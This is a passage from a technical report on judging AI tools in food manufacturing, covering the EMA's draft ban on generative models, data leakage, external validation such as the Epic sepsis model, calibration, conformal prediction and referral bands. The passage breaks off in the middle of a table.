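The ban on generative models is the most disputed part of Annex 22. The draft attracted about 1,300 comments. Brendan Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) told Cell & Gene (2026) that the feedback favoured judging AI by its use and risk rather than its technology.

The agency held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the workshop's official page, lists the questions, several of which concern guardrails, or checks that block or flag bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails stop fabricated data, how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight is enough.

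The ban is still in the published text, which remained a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

Drapeau explains why language models fit the draft's controls badly. A drug maker cannot inspect the huge body of text used to train a commercial model, so it cannot prove that the text excluded its test cases. The model's explanation of an answer is more generated text, which may not describe how the model reached that answer. The model can also give a high probability to a false sentence, so a threshold on that probability won't reliably produce an "undecided". The supplier may change the model without the drug maker noticing, which makes earlier test results unreliable.

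Some of these problems have partial solutions. The draft allows a company to collect test data after training. A drug maker could freeze one version of a language model on its own computers and test it on incident reports written later, which the model cannot have seen. It could also set the model to always choose the most probable next word, which makes the output far more repeatable. But the model can still make the same mistake repeatedly, and neither step gives it a reliable way to flag uncertain answers.

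Drapeau argues against a categorical ban on the grounds that drug makers already control variable processes, including the work of their own staff, whom they train, test and check. He proposes qualifying a person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and testing that person with planted errors such as an invented reference. If the supplier updates the system, the company must reassess the qualification. This is more demanding than a general course on AI, but it depends on people catching well-written mistakes under time pressure. Drapeau concedes that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checking, makes such mistakes harder to catch.

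A ban based on the type of technology is easy for inspectors to enforce, and it protects companies that could not run such tests properly. But it treats different tasks alike. The FSA's use of GPT to extract findings from laboratory reports might well count as critical under the draft's definition, because a misread allergen result would corrupt safety data. But staff could compare a sample of the extracted findings with the original reports and measure the error rate. If they used a language model to judge whether a batch of salmon is safe to ship, they would have no source document to compare the answer with, and a laboratory culture would give better evidence.

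For now, the case for excluding generative models is much stronger for decisions that release product or set a critical limit without independent evidence than for work that staff can check against a source, provided that the company controls the model version and keeps measuring its errors.

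## Judging the validation evidence

The rules largely leave a food company to decide whether a tool's test results are good enough. Those results are often a single figure, such as "98% accurate at detecting contaminated lots". How far a company can trust that figure depends on what the testers accepted as the right answer, where their samples came from, and how they kept test data separate from training data. It also depends on whether anyone has tried the tool at another site or run it live in a plant.

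### The reference method

Accuracy means agreement with a reference method, so a high accuracy figure can be worthless if the reference is poor. Xu and Lu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Computer Vision for Food Inspection*, warn against labelling food as fresh or spoiled by its days in storage, because a model may then learn to estimate elapsed time. If a box of fish spent three hours on a warm dock on its first day, its label would still be "day 1", and the model would be marked correct for calling it fresh.

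The reference also has to cover the levels that matter for the decision. Batayhi, Özgölet and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Food Analysis*, used infrared light to measure how much sunflower or peanut paste was in adulterated tahini. On data kept out of training, their corrected equation reached a median R² of 0.988, where 1 means perfect prediction. But the blends ranged up to 100% adulterant, and the method's detection limit was between about 9% and 22%. Laboratory tests can detect peanut at milligrams per kilogram, at least a thousand times lower. As Batayhi and colleagues point out, a negative scan cannot rule out traces of peanut that could harm an allergic customer.

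The standard ISO 16140-2 covers how to compare a new microbiological test with a reference method. Bahroun and Abdeljaouad note that EU law also ranks the methods official laboratories may use, and that predictive accuracy alone doesn't authorise a replacement.

### Where the samples came from

Naturally contaminated food is scarce, so researchers often prepare their own. Xu and Lu describe a study in which a camera sorted maize kernels by their level of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, using kernels prepared at set concentrations. Accuracy was 95.56% overall but 88.67% in independent validation. Neither figure shows how accurately the camera would sort kernels that became mouldy in a field or silo, where the toxin may come with other damage.

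Even ordinary produce can be harder to judge outside the original dataset. In another study that Xu and Lu cite, a low-cost grading system scored 98.6% on its banana test images but 93.8% on actual bananas. Its error rate more than quadrupled, from 1.4% to 6.2%.

Some developers fill gaps in their data with artificial spectra or images. This can help a model learn, but a thousand artificial spectra based on one batch still represent only that batch. Bahroun and Abdeljaouad therefore want developers to test on real samples that neither the model nor the artificial data generator has used.

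### Leakage between training and test data

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test samples reaches the model while developers are building it. This could easily have happened in the tahini study, which had 55 physical samples but 1,554 spectra, because the team scanned each blend 14 to 17 times and each pure tahini about 150 times. If the team had shuffled the spectra and set aside 30% for testing, almost every sample would have had scans in both the training and test sets. A model could then recognise a blend by some quirk, such as its texture, and repeat the answer it had learned, scoring well without being able to measure peanut paste in a new jar.

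Batayhi and colleagues avoided this by keeping all scans of a sample together in either the training or the test set. In a harder test, they withheld one production lot and the ten blends made from it, and repeated this for each of the five lots. Another adulteration study, *An Interpretable Kolmogorov–Arnold Network for FTIR Detection and Quantification of Adulteration*, also kept each blend's scans together, but the same brands appeared in training and testing. Its main result is therefore weak evidence of performance on a new brand, which the researchers assessed separately.

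Leakage can make a small study look much larger than it is. One avocado study in Xu and Lu's review followed 80 fruits, took 551 images and cut the images into 44,096 patches. The model predicted the days left until ripeness with an average error of 1.17 days, but patches from the same image appeared in both the training and test sets, so the result doesn't measure how well the model would do on an avocado it had never seen. The study also has at most 80 independent samples, because patches from the same fruit aren't independent.

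*Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* (2026) reports that many near-infrared researchers give far less attention to how they split data between training and testing than to how they design the network. A model that does well on a random split may do worse when researchers hold out whole batches, seasons or instruments. A buyer can ask whether the supplier split the data by scan, fruit, lot or plant. If the supplier split it by scan, the buyer should ask for another test.

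Choosing a threshold on the test data is leakage too, so developers who do this need fresh samples to find out how well the threshold works.

### Accuracy when the hazard is rare

A fair test can still produce a misleading percentage. *Sensitivity* is the share of contaminated items that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean items that it passes. Suppose both are 95%, and 1% of lots are contaminated. Among 10,000 lots:

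- 100 are contaminated, and the test flags 95 of them
- 9,900 are clean, and the test wrongly flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 flagged lots are contaminated, or 16.1%. This share is the *positive predictive value*. If p is the share of all lots that are contaminated, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Overall, the test is 95% accurate, which is lower than the 99% for a program that calls every lot safe.

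The positive predictive value changes greatly with the contamination rate, even if the test itself stays the same:

| Lots contaminated | Flagged lots that are contaminated | Passed lots that are contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |

Developers often test on equal numbers of clean and contaminated samples, as in the top row. A buyer whose plant matches the third row should recalculate the figure before deciding how many false alarms the laboratory can handle.

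Even at 16%, flagged lots are well above the 2.5% threshold for holding a lot in the earlier example, and passed lots are well below it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a supplier reports that its tool caught all 59 contaminated samples in a test. If the true miss rate were 5%, the tool would have a 95% chance of catching each sample and a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of catching all 59. The result therefore supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. To support a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the tool would have to catch all of 299 contaminated samples, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

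When a test misses no contaminated samples, dividing 3 by the number of those samples approximates the highest miss rate compatible with the result, though only roughly for small tests. Ten contaminated samples without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, which offers little reassurance about a serious hazard.

A test result that exactly matches the target doesn't prove that a model meets the standard either. The imaginary salmon plant requires its model to flag at least 90% of contaminated lots. If the model flags 27 of 30 in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 24%. The plant would need the model to flag 29 contaminated lots without a miss to be 95% confident that it meets the standard.

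Clean samples don't count towards these totals. A plant with 10 contaminated lots a year would take almost six years to collect 59. The samples also need to be independent. If the 59 are repeat scans of five lots, the evidence is closer to five successes out of five, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

### External validation

External validation tests a model on data from plants, periods or instruments that were absent from the data used to build it. Bittsánszky and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. A test in the same plant a year later shows whether performance lasts, and a test with another camera or operator shows whether it holds when the equipment or staff change. A test in another plant is stronger evidence for general use.

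Xu and Lu describe a model that estimates the vitamin C, soluble solids and protein in apples. Its developers built it on 96 samples from 2023 and tested it on 48 from 2024, with R² values between 0.78 and 0.84. These results are evidence that the model can work in a second year. But the apples came from the same groups of varieties and origins, and the study described only one laboratory imaging system. A supplier who calls such a model "externally validated" should say that only the year was new.

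### The Epic sepsis model

A well-documented case from medicine shows what an outside test can reveal. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic had reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure of discrimination is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

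*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 18% of stays, and about one in eight of those alerts was correct. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.

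Much of the gap in accuracy came from how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated onset by when clinicians acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened.

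A food plant could make the same mistake by training a model to predict which lots its staff would reject. The model would learn what makes staff suspicious, and any contaminated lots they had released would be labeled clean in the training data.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

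Epic also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is a fairer defence, because those patients could have benefited. But the model raised alerts during 6,971 hospital stays, about 38 for each of those patients, and checking that many alerts leaves staff less time for other work.

Michigan's result didn't hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first model ranged from 0.47, which means it ranked patients slightly worse than chance would, to 0.83, which matched Epic's claim.

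In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four health systems after they had switched. The old model kept producing scores in the background without alerting anyone, so the team could compare the two versions on the same patients. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

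The new model still needs local checks. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. On a scale of 0 to 100, that threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

The results also exclude 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients became septic in their first hour without the blood count the model needs. The study didn't measure whether the new model saves lives. Epic said more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

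### Testing in a working plant

In a prospective evaluation, the testers fix the model and its threshold first, then try them on new cases as they arrive. This can expose problems that may not show up in old records, such as results that come too late to stop a delivery. Bittsánszky and colleagues include such trials in their five-level scale of evidence. The right-hand column applies their scale to the salmon plant.

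| Level | What the testers did | Salmon example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested only in laboratory, simulated or highly curated conditions | Researchers add *Listeria* to salmon in a laboratory |
| 2 | Analysed past data from one site, device or narrow dataset | A developer tests the model on one plant's old records |
| 3 | Tested on live operational data, with alert rules set in advance, in a limited setting | One plant scores every new lot for three months |
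| 4 | Tested across several sites, seasons, devices or products | Five plants test the same model |
| 5 | Built the model into an auditable decision process, with human oversight, error handling, version control and a fallback | The plant acts on the scores, logs every override and has a procedure for missing data |

If a study fits two levels, Bittsánszky and colleagues assign the lower one unless its researchers clearly demonstrate the higher. They present the levels as practical categories, not a formal grading system, and consider level 5 rare.

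The scale mixes evidence from tests in new settings with evidence from live trials. As the rules are worded, a test on old records from five plants could reach level 4 even if nobody had run the model live, while a careful live trial in one plant would stay at level 3. Xu and Lu avoid this problem by treating transfer to new settings and prospective impact as partly independent, though they note their scheme is unvalidated. A buyer should ask for both a test in a new setting and a live trial.

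Published live trials of the newest tools are hard to find. In their September 2026 review of generative models and foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, Bahroun and Abdeljaouad found 41 reports that directly tested such models on food. Of these, 23 compared results with experiments or a reference method, 13 used only datasets or model benchmarks, and 5 relied on human, sensory or expert assessment. None documented a prospective evaluation in a real industrial setting.

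That zero has several possible explanations. The reviewers searched only one database, Scopus, for journal articles and reviews in English. They left out conference papers, preprints and company reports, where a manufacturer might describe a plant trial. Also, 33 of the 41 reports came out in 2025 or the first half of 2026, so there had been little time for trials to follow. The reviewers later searched Scopus more broadly and found five more reports that probably qualified, but still no industrial trial.

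The review also covers only part of food AI. It leaves out the FDA's import models, which use classical machine learning and which the agency tested prospectively. The reviewers didn't record how many of the 23 studies had guarded against leakage, so the count doesn't show that those studies are sound. The review gives a buyer good reason to ask the supplier of a generative tool for plant data, but it doesn't rule out that such data exist.

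### Silent running

Developers can fairly object that prospective trials keep useful tools out of plants. Suppose a plant has 10 contaminated lots a year and its routine sampling catches one. A tool that catches nine would stop eight more. If the plant spends a year on a trial before using the tool, those eight lots reach the shops. At the earlier figure of $195,000 each, they would cost $1.56 million, while 90 needless holds would cost only $450,000.

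But this calculation assumes that the tool catches nine lots in ten, which is what the trial is supposed to test. The objection is strongest when a tool can only add precautions, for example by choosing extra lots to test while routine sampling continues. A bad tool would then waste laboratory time and might teach staff to ignore alerts, but every existing protection would remain. The objection is much weaker when the tool would replace a test, because a tool that performs worse than expected could then let through more contaminated food than before.

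In silent running, also called shadow mode, the tool scores each lot as it would in real use, but the people making decisions don't see the scores, and the existing controls continue. The plant later compares the scores with laboratory results. The FDA tested its import models this way. Bahroun and Abdeljaouad recommend a silent stage after external testing, followed by supervised use with rules for when to escalate a case and when to stop using the tool.

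The best time to run a model silently is before anyone depends on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. Alerts from the new model may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. That could have made the model look more accurate than it was, although sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels.

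A silent trial can reveal misses only if the plant also tests lots that the model would pass. Suppose the salmon plant produces 250 lots in three months and cultures one in ten, as its routine sampling requires. If 1% of lots are contaminated, there is a 78% chance that all 25 cultures come back negative. The plant would learn how many lots it would have had to hold and how often sensor data went missing, but almost nothing about the miss rate. It could learn more by culturing more lots during the trial or pooling its results with other plants that use the same model. Until it has enough positive lots, it should keep its routine sampling, even if the trial produces no known misses.

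## Checking stated probabilities and error ranges

The salmon plant holds any lot whose estimated probability of contamination is above 2.5%. That rule works only if about 2% of the lots given a 2% estimate are contaminated. A high AUC can't establish this, because it measures only how well the model ranks lots by risk.

A model is well calibrated if the following holds for every probability x that it gives:

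share of contaminated lots among those given probability x = x

Nobody can check the probability for a single lot, because the lot turns out to be either contaminated or clean. The plant has to compare groups of lots with their laboratory results. Suppose it runs the model silently on 1,000 lots and cultures all of them:

| Stated probability | Lots | Expected contaminated | Actually contaminated | Actual rate |
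|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 24 | 3% |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 30 | 20% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 26 | 52% |
| All lots | 1,000 | 51 | 80 | 8% |

The model ranks these lots fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79, but its probabilities are too low in all three groups, which is a fail-dangerous error. This matters most in the first group. The plant would release those 800 lots because the predicted 2% is below the threshold, but their actual rate of 3% is above it. At the costs used earlier, releasing them would cost $4.68 million for the 24 missed lots, while holding all 800 would waste $3.88 million on the 776 clean ones.

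### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The salmon model's three points all lie above it, because contamination is more common than the model predicts. On axes that run from 0 to 100%, the first point is so close to the diagonal that a reader could easily miss the error. The plant should therefore draw a second diagram that enlarges the region around 2.5%.

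Grouping cases can also hide errors, so *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding a smooth curve fitted to the individual cases. One example is a model that estimates the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. When 38,642 patients were sorted into ten groups by estimated risk, nine of the ten plotted points fell below 20%. The model's worst errors were at higher risks, where the grouped points gave almost no information. Those errors may do little harm, since doctors would probably treat high-risk and very high-risk patients the same way. Calibration was very good between 5% and 10%, where treatment decisions are more likely to change. The salmon model has the opposite problem, because its smallest error falls right at the threshold, where even a small error could change a decision.

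The diagram also needs confidence intervals. With 24 contaminated lots out of 800, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 4.4%, so the plant can't be sure that the rate exceeds 2.5%. Telling a 3% rate from a 2.5% rate would take results from roughly 4,500 lots that were given that estimate. Until the plant has more results, holding the lots is the cautious choice.

A probability that is correct on average for a group can still be wrong for part of it. Suppose two slicing lines each produced half of the 800 lots, and 4 lots from the first line and 20 from the second were contaminated. The contamination rates are then 1% and 5%, so the plant should release lots from the first line and hold lots from the second, although the model gives every lot a 2% probability of contamination. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support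 medical decisions*, consider it practically impossible to achieve perfect calibration for every combination of inputs. But a separate diagram for each line, product or season can reveal large differences like this one.

### Summary measures and their weaknesses

Suppliers may offer one or two numbers in place of the diagram. The simplest is the *observed-to-expected ratio*, which divides the number of contaminated lots by the sum of the stated probabilities:

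O:E = 80 / 51 = 1.57

The ideal ratio is 1, but this plant has 57% more contaminated lots than the model predicts. The ratio can hide errors because those in opposite directions cancel out. If the three groups had contained 8, 17 and 26 contaminated lots, the ratio would be 1, although the last group's rate would still be 52% instead of 40%.

The *calibration intercept* and *calibration slope* use log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. An analyst finds the intercept, a, by fitting

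log-odds(actual) = a + log-odds(stated)

and then finds the slope, b, in a second fit:

log-odds(actual) = a + b × log-odds(stated)

The salmon model's intercept is 0.58, above the ideal of 0, which means that its probabilities are too low on average. Its slope is 1.05, close to the ideal of 1. A slope below 1 would mean that the probabilities are too high for the riskiest lots and too low for the safest.

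A model can therefore have a good slope but bad probabilities, as is the case here. The heart attack model has the reverse pattern, with an O:E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of the 40 papers they looked at that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

The salmon model's pattern also occurs in practice. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* tested a score that predicts whether a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In this Taiwanese city, the slope was 0.90, statistically compatible with 1, but the intercept was 0.71, which means the actual odds were about twice the predicted odds. Doctors there could use the score to rank patients, but its probabilities needed local correction.

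The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a contaminated lot and 0 for a clean one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The salmon model has a Brier score of 0.062, where lower is better, and a program that gave every lot the overall rate of 8% would score 0.074. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration, so a low value doesn't prove good calibration, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns. The score also depends on how rare the hazard is. If 1% of lots are contaminated, a program that gives every lot a probability of zero scores 0.01, which looks excellent. Correcting the stated probability for the salmon model's first group from 2% to 3% would improve its score by only 0.00008, even though the correction changes the decision for 800 lots.

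The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of lots in each group:

ECE = Σ (lots in group / all lots) × |observed rate − stated probability|

For the salmon model, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. Even with an average error this small, the errors may fall near the threshold. The ECE also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. If the groups had contained 8, 0 and 14 contaminated lots, it would again be 0.029, but the model would be overestimating the risk in every group. A program that gives every lot a risk of 8% has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't separate higher-risk lots from lower-risk ones.

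The ECE also depends on the choice of groups, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that fixed groups can bias it substantially. If the probabilities were split into five equal ranges, starting with 0 to 20%, the salmon model's first two groups would merge. The merged group would have an average estimate of 3.3% and an actual rate of 5.7%, which would hide the error at the 2.5% threshold. A buyer who receives only an ECE should ask for the diagram.

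### Correcting the probabilities

If a model ranks lots well but gives poor probabilities, the plant may not need to rebuild it. The plant can try *recalibration*, which means fitting a formula that converts the model's outputs into better probabilities. It does this with laboratory results for lots that the developers did not use in training, then checks the formula on further lots.

Platt scaling fits the intercept and slope from the slope equation above. Because it estimates only two numbers, it can work with a modest amount of data, but it assumes that the model's errors follow the simple form of that equation.

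Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the model's score rises, and finds the probabilities that best fit the data under that constraint. This flexibility requires more data. If none of the 60 lowest-scoring lots is contaminated, isotonic regression gives future lots in that range a probability of zero, although 60 clean lots are compatible with a contamination rate of almost 5%.

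Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, T, so it needs the least data. In the two-category case it works as follows:

log-odds(new) = log-odds(stated) / T

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, which helps with overconfident neural networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this simple method was often the most effective. But it can't move a probability across 50%, so it can't turn the salmon model's 40% into 52%.

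| Stated | Actual | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling (T = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3.3% | 3% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 16.8% | 20% | 13.8% |
| 40% | 52% | 56.7% | 52% | 41.6% |

Isotonic regression matches the actual rates perfectly only because the table uses the same 1,000 lots for fitting and checking. On new lots, it would probably do worse.

None of these methods improves the ranking. Temperature scaling keeps the lots in the same order, as does Platt scaling with a positive slope. Isotonic regression also keeps the order, except where it creates ties. The 24 contaminated lots in the salmon model's first group therefore stay mixed with the 776 clean ones.

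All three methods raise that group above 2.5%, so the plant would hold all 1,000 lots. The cost of its errors would fall from $5.4 million to $4.6 million, but the share of correct decisions would drop from 83.2% to 8%. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, its probabilities improved but its classification accuracy also fell, though by less than in this example.

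But a plant that holds every lot doesn't need the model. To release some of the 800 lots safely, the plant needs information that separates the contaminated lots from the rest, such as which slicing line each lot came from.

### Corrections after conditions change

Recalibration works best when new cases resemble those used to fit it. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports one image-recognition test in which temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.16% to 1.14% on images like the training images.

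Recent studies report much weaker results when inputs change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction on ordinary text and then put the text in capitals, which raised the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. The original correction reduced the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalized text would have reduced it to 0.116, so the original achieved 63% of the possible improvement.

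A correction fitted on clear satellite images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones. In one case described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. Recalibration can also increase the error. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that it helped with mildly distorted images, but temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.034 at the most severe level of distortion.

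These experiments used artificial distortions or data far from food. The closest industrial evidence comes from drug research. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) sorted AstraZeneca's results from 15 laboratory tests by date, trained models on earlier periods and tested them on later ones. The data changed more over time in tests for a single drug project than in general tests such as solubility, probably because chemists moved from one family of compounds to another. More elaborate methods, such as averaging 25 neural networks, improved calibration on the general tests but not on the project-specific ones. A food plant that often changes recipes or suppliers may face a similar problem.

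One kind of change has a simple remedy. If contamination becomes more common but contaminated lots still look the same to the model, the plant can shift all the log-odds by a constant:

log-odds(new) = log-odds(stated) + log-odds(new rate) − log-odds(old rate)

If the contamination rate rises from 5% to 8%, a stated 2% probability of contamination should be adjusted to 3.3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) suggests estimating the new rate from 50 to 200 cases with known outcomes. That may be too few for a rare hazard. Finding 4 contaminated lots out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of 3% to 19%, and finding 16 out of 200 is consistent with 5% to 13%.

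### Error ranges with conformal prediction

A model that predicts a quantity needs an error range instead of a probability. *Conformal prediction* is a way to build one from the model's past errors, without assuming that those errors follow a bell curve. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a model that predicts bacterial counts, a plant could apply it as follows:

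1. Collect 99 batches that have both a prediction and a laboratory count, none of them used to build the model.
2. For each batch, calculate a score: the size of the gap between the predicted and measured counts, in log units. One log unit is a factor of ten.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an error rate, such as 10%, and multiply 99 + 1 by 1 − 0.10. The answer is 90, so take the 90th smallest score. (If the answer isn't a whole number, round it up.)
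5. Add and subtract that score from every new prediction.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.6 log units, a predicted count of 1,000 cells per gram gets a range of about 250 to 4,000.

The method works because the error for a new batch produced under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even for a poor model, though its ranges will be too wide to be useful.

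If only underestimates are dangerous, the plant can score each batch as the measured count minus the predicted count, keeping the sign. This gives an upper limit that the true count stays below in at least 90% of batches on average. Stricter limits need more data. A 1% error rate requires at least 99 batches, and a 0.1% rate requires at least 999.

The 90% is an average over many possible sets of 99 batches. For any one set, the true share of batches inside the range could easily fall between about 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using around 1,000 cases, which typically narrows that spread to between 88% and 92%.

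The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the plant's products. If 90% of batches are whole fillets and 10% are sliced, the ranges could contain the true count for every fillet batch and for no sliced batch, and the plant would still meet its 90% target. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that, in general, no method can guarantee 90% for each individual case. The plant can get a separate guarantee for sliced fish by setting the range for sliced fish from sliced batches alone.

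For classifiers, conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, which may contain "clean", "contaminated" or both. Its guarantee applies to all lots taken together, so it can be almost worthless when a hazard is rare. In the 1,000-lot example, a program that always answered "clean" would be right for 920 lots. It would satisfy a 90% guarantee but miss every contaminated lot. The plant can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for the "contaminated" answer, using only contaminated lots. It would need at least nine of them for a 90% guarantee and many more for a stable one.

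The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. If the 99 batches all come from winter, the range may be too narrow in July, when fish spends longer on warm docks. Angelopoulos and Bates describe extensions for some kinds of change, but the ordinary method does not detect when its range has become wrong.

### Setting a referral band

A batch should go to the laboratory if the plant's limit falls inside the prediction's error range. If the range is 250 to 4,000 cells per gram, the plant can act on the prediction when its limit is 5,000, but should send the batch to the laboratory when its limit is 2,000.

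For a probability, the plant can derive a referral band from costs, as it did for the 2.5% threshold. Suppose a next-day test costs C_R per lot and reliably settles whether the lot is contaminated, while an ordinary hold means waiting several days for a culture. Referral is the cheapest option when it costs less than the expected loss from releasing the lot, p × C_FN, and less than the expected loss from holding it, (1 − p) × C_FP. Both conditions are met when

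C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

If the test costs $3,500, the referral band runs from 1.8% to 30%. The plant tests the 950 lots in the first two groups and holds the 50 in the third. It would do the same with the corrected rates of 3%, 20% and 52%, so here the band also keeps the model's poor calibration from changing any decisions. The total cost is about $3.4 million, compared with $4.6 million for holding everything. If the test cost more than $4,875, the band would disappear and the single threshold of 2.5% would apply again.

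If the laboratory does not have room for 950 extra tests, the plant should test the lots nearest the threshold first, because testing those lots saves the most money. At the corrected rates, a test saves $1,350 on a lot at 3% and $500 on a lot at 20%.

To see whether referral is working, the plant can plot the model's error rate against the share of cases it decides. At the right-hand edge, the model decides every case. Further left, the plant refers more cases, starting with the least certain. If the error rate falls from right to left, the uncertainty score is picking out likely mistakes. If the curve is flat, using the score works no better than referring cases at random.

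The plant should set its acceptable error rate before looking at the curve, then find the largest share of cases that keeps errors within that rate. It should draw a separate curve for missed contaminated lots, because the overall error rate mostly reflects results on clean lots.

### Calibration and referral in New York restaurant inspections

Cai and Tsai (2026), in *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025*, tested both ideas on official data from 55,454 inspections of 20,082 restaurants, caterers, school kitchens and similar businesses. About 8% of the inspections counted as high-risk, meaning they found at least two critical violations or any that remained unresolved. The model used only information available before each inspection, such as the type of business, its past violations and the comments from up to three earlier inspections.

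The researchers trained the model on inspections before July 2024, chose its settings and thresholds using those from the second half of 2024, and tested it on 8,484 inspections from 2025.

The model's AUC was 0.846, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.012, compared with 0.025 for the best competing model. Its Brier score was 0.063, while giving every inspection the average risk would score about 0.076. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 44.5% of the high-risk inspections, and 41.8% of the inspections it flagged were high-risk.

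The ECE deserves an independent check, which is possible because the code and data are public. Cai and Tsai trained the model on batches with roughly equal numbers of high-risk and other inspections. This usually makes the predicted probabilities of high risk too high, and their article doesn't describe correcting them afterward. It also doesn't describe recalibrating the competing models, which might have narrowed the gap.

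The model expresses its uncertainty through two outputs, which represent the evidence for high risk, H, and the evidence for low risk, L:

probability of high risk = (H + 1) / (H + L + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (H + L + 2)

With no evidence on either side, the probability is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. If H is 0 and L is 18, the probability is 5% and the uncertainty is 0.1.

Under these formulas, uncertainty can never be more than twice the probability, so an inspection with a 2% estimate can't have an uncertainty above 0.04. The model therefore can't represent "probably low risk, but based on very little information". This is a serious gap for a new restaurant with no inspection history, and it affects the low estimates, which are the ones that lead to fail-dangerous errors.

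Cai and Tsai then referred the most uncertain cases. F1 in the table below combines the share of high-risk inspections found with the share of flagged inspections that were truly high-risk:

| Target share of cases decided by the model | F1 | High-risk inspections found, among decided cases |
|---|---|---|
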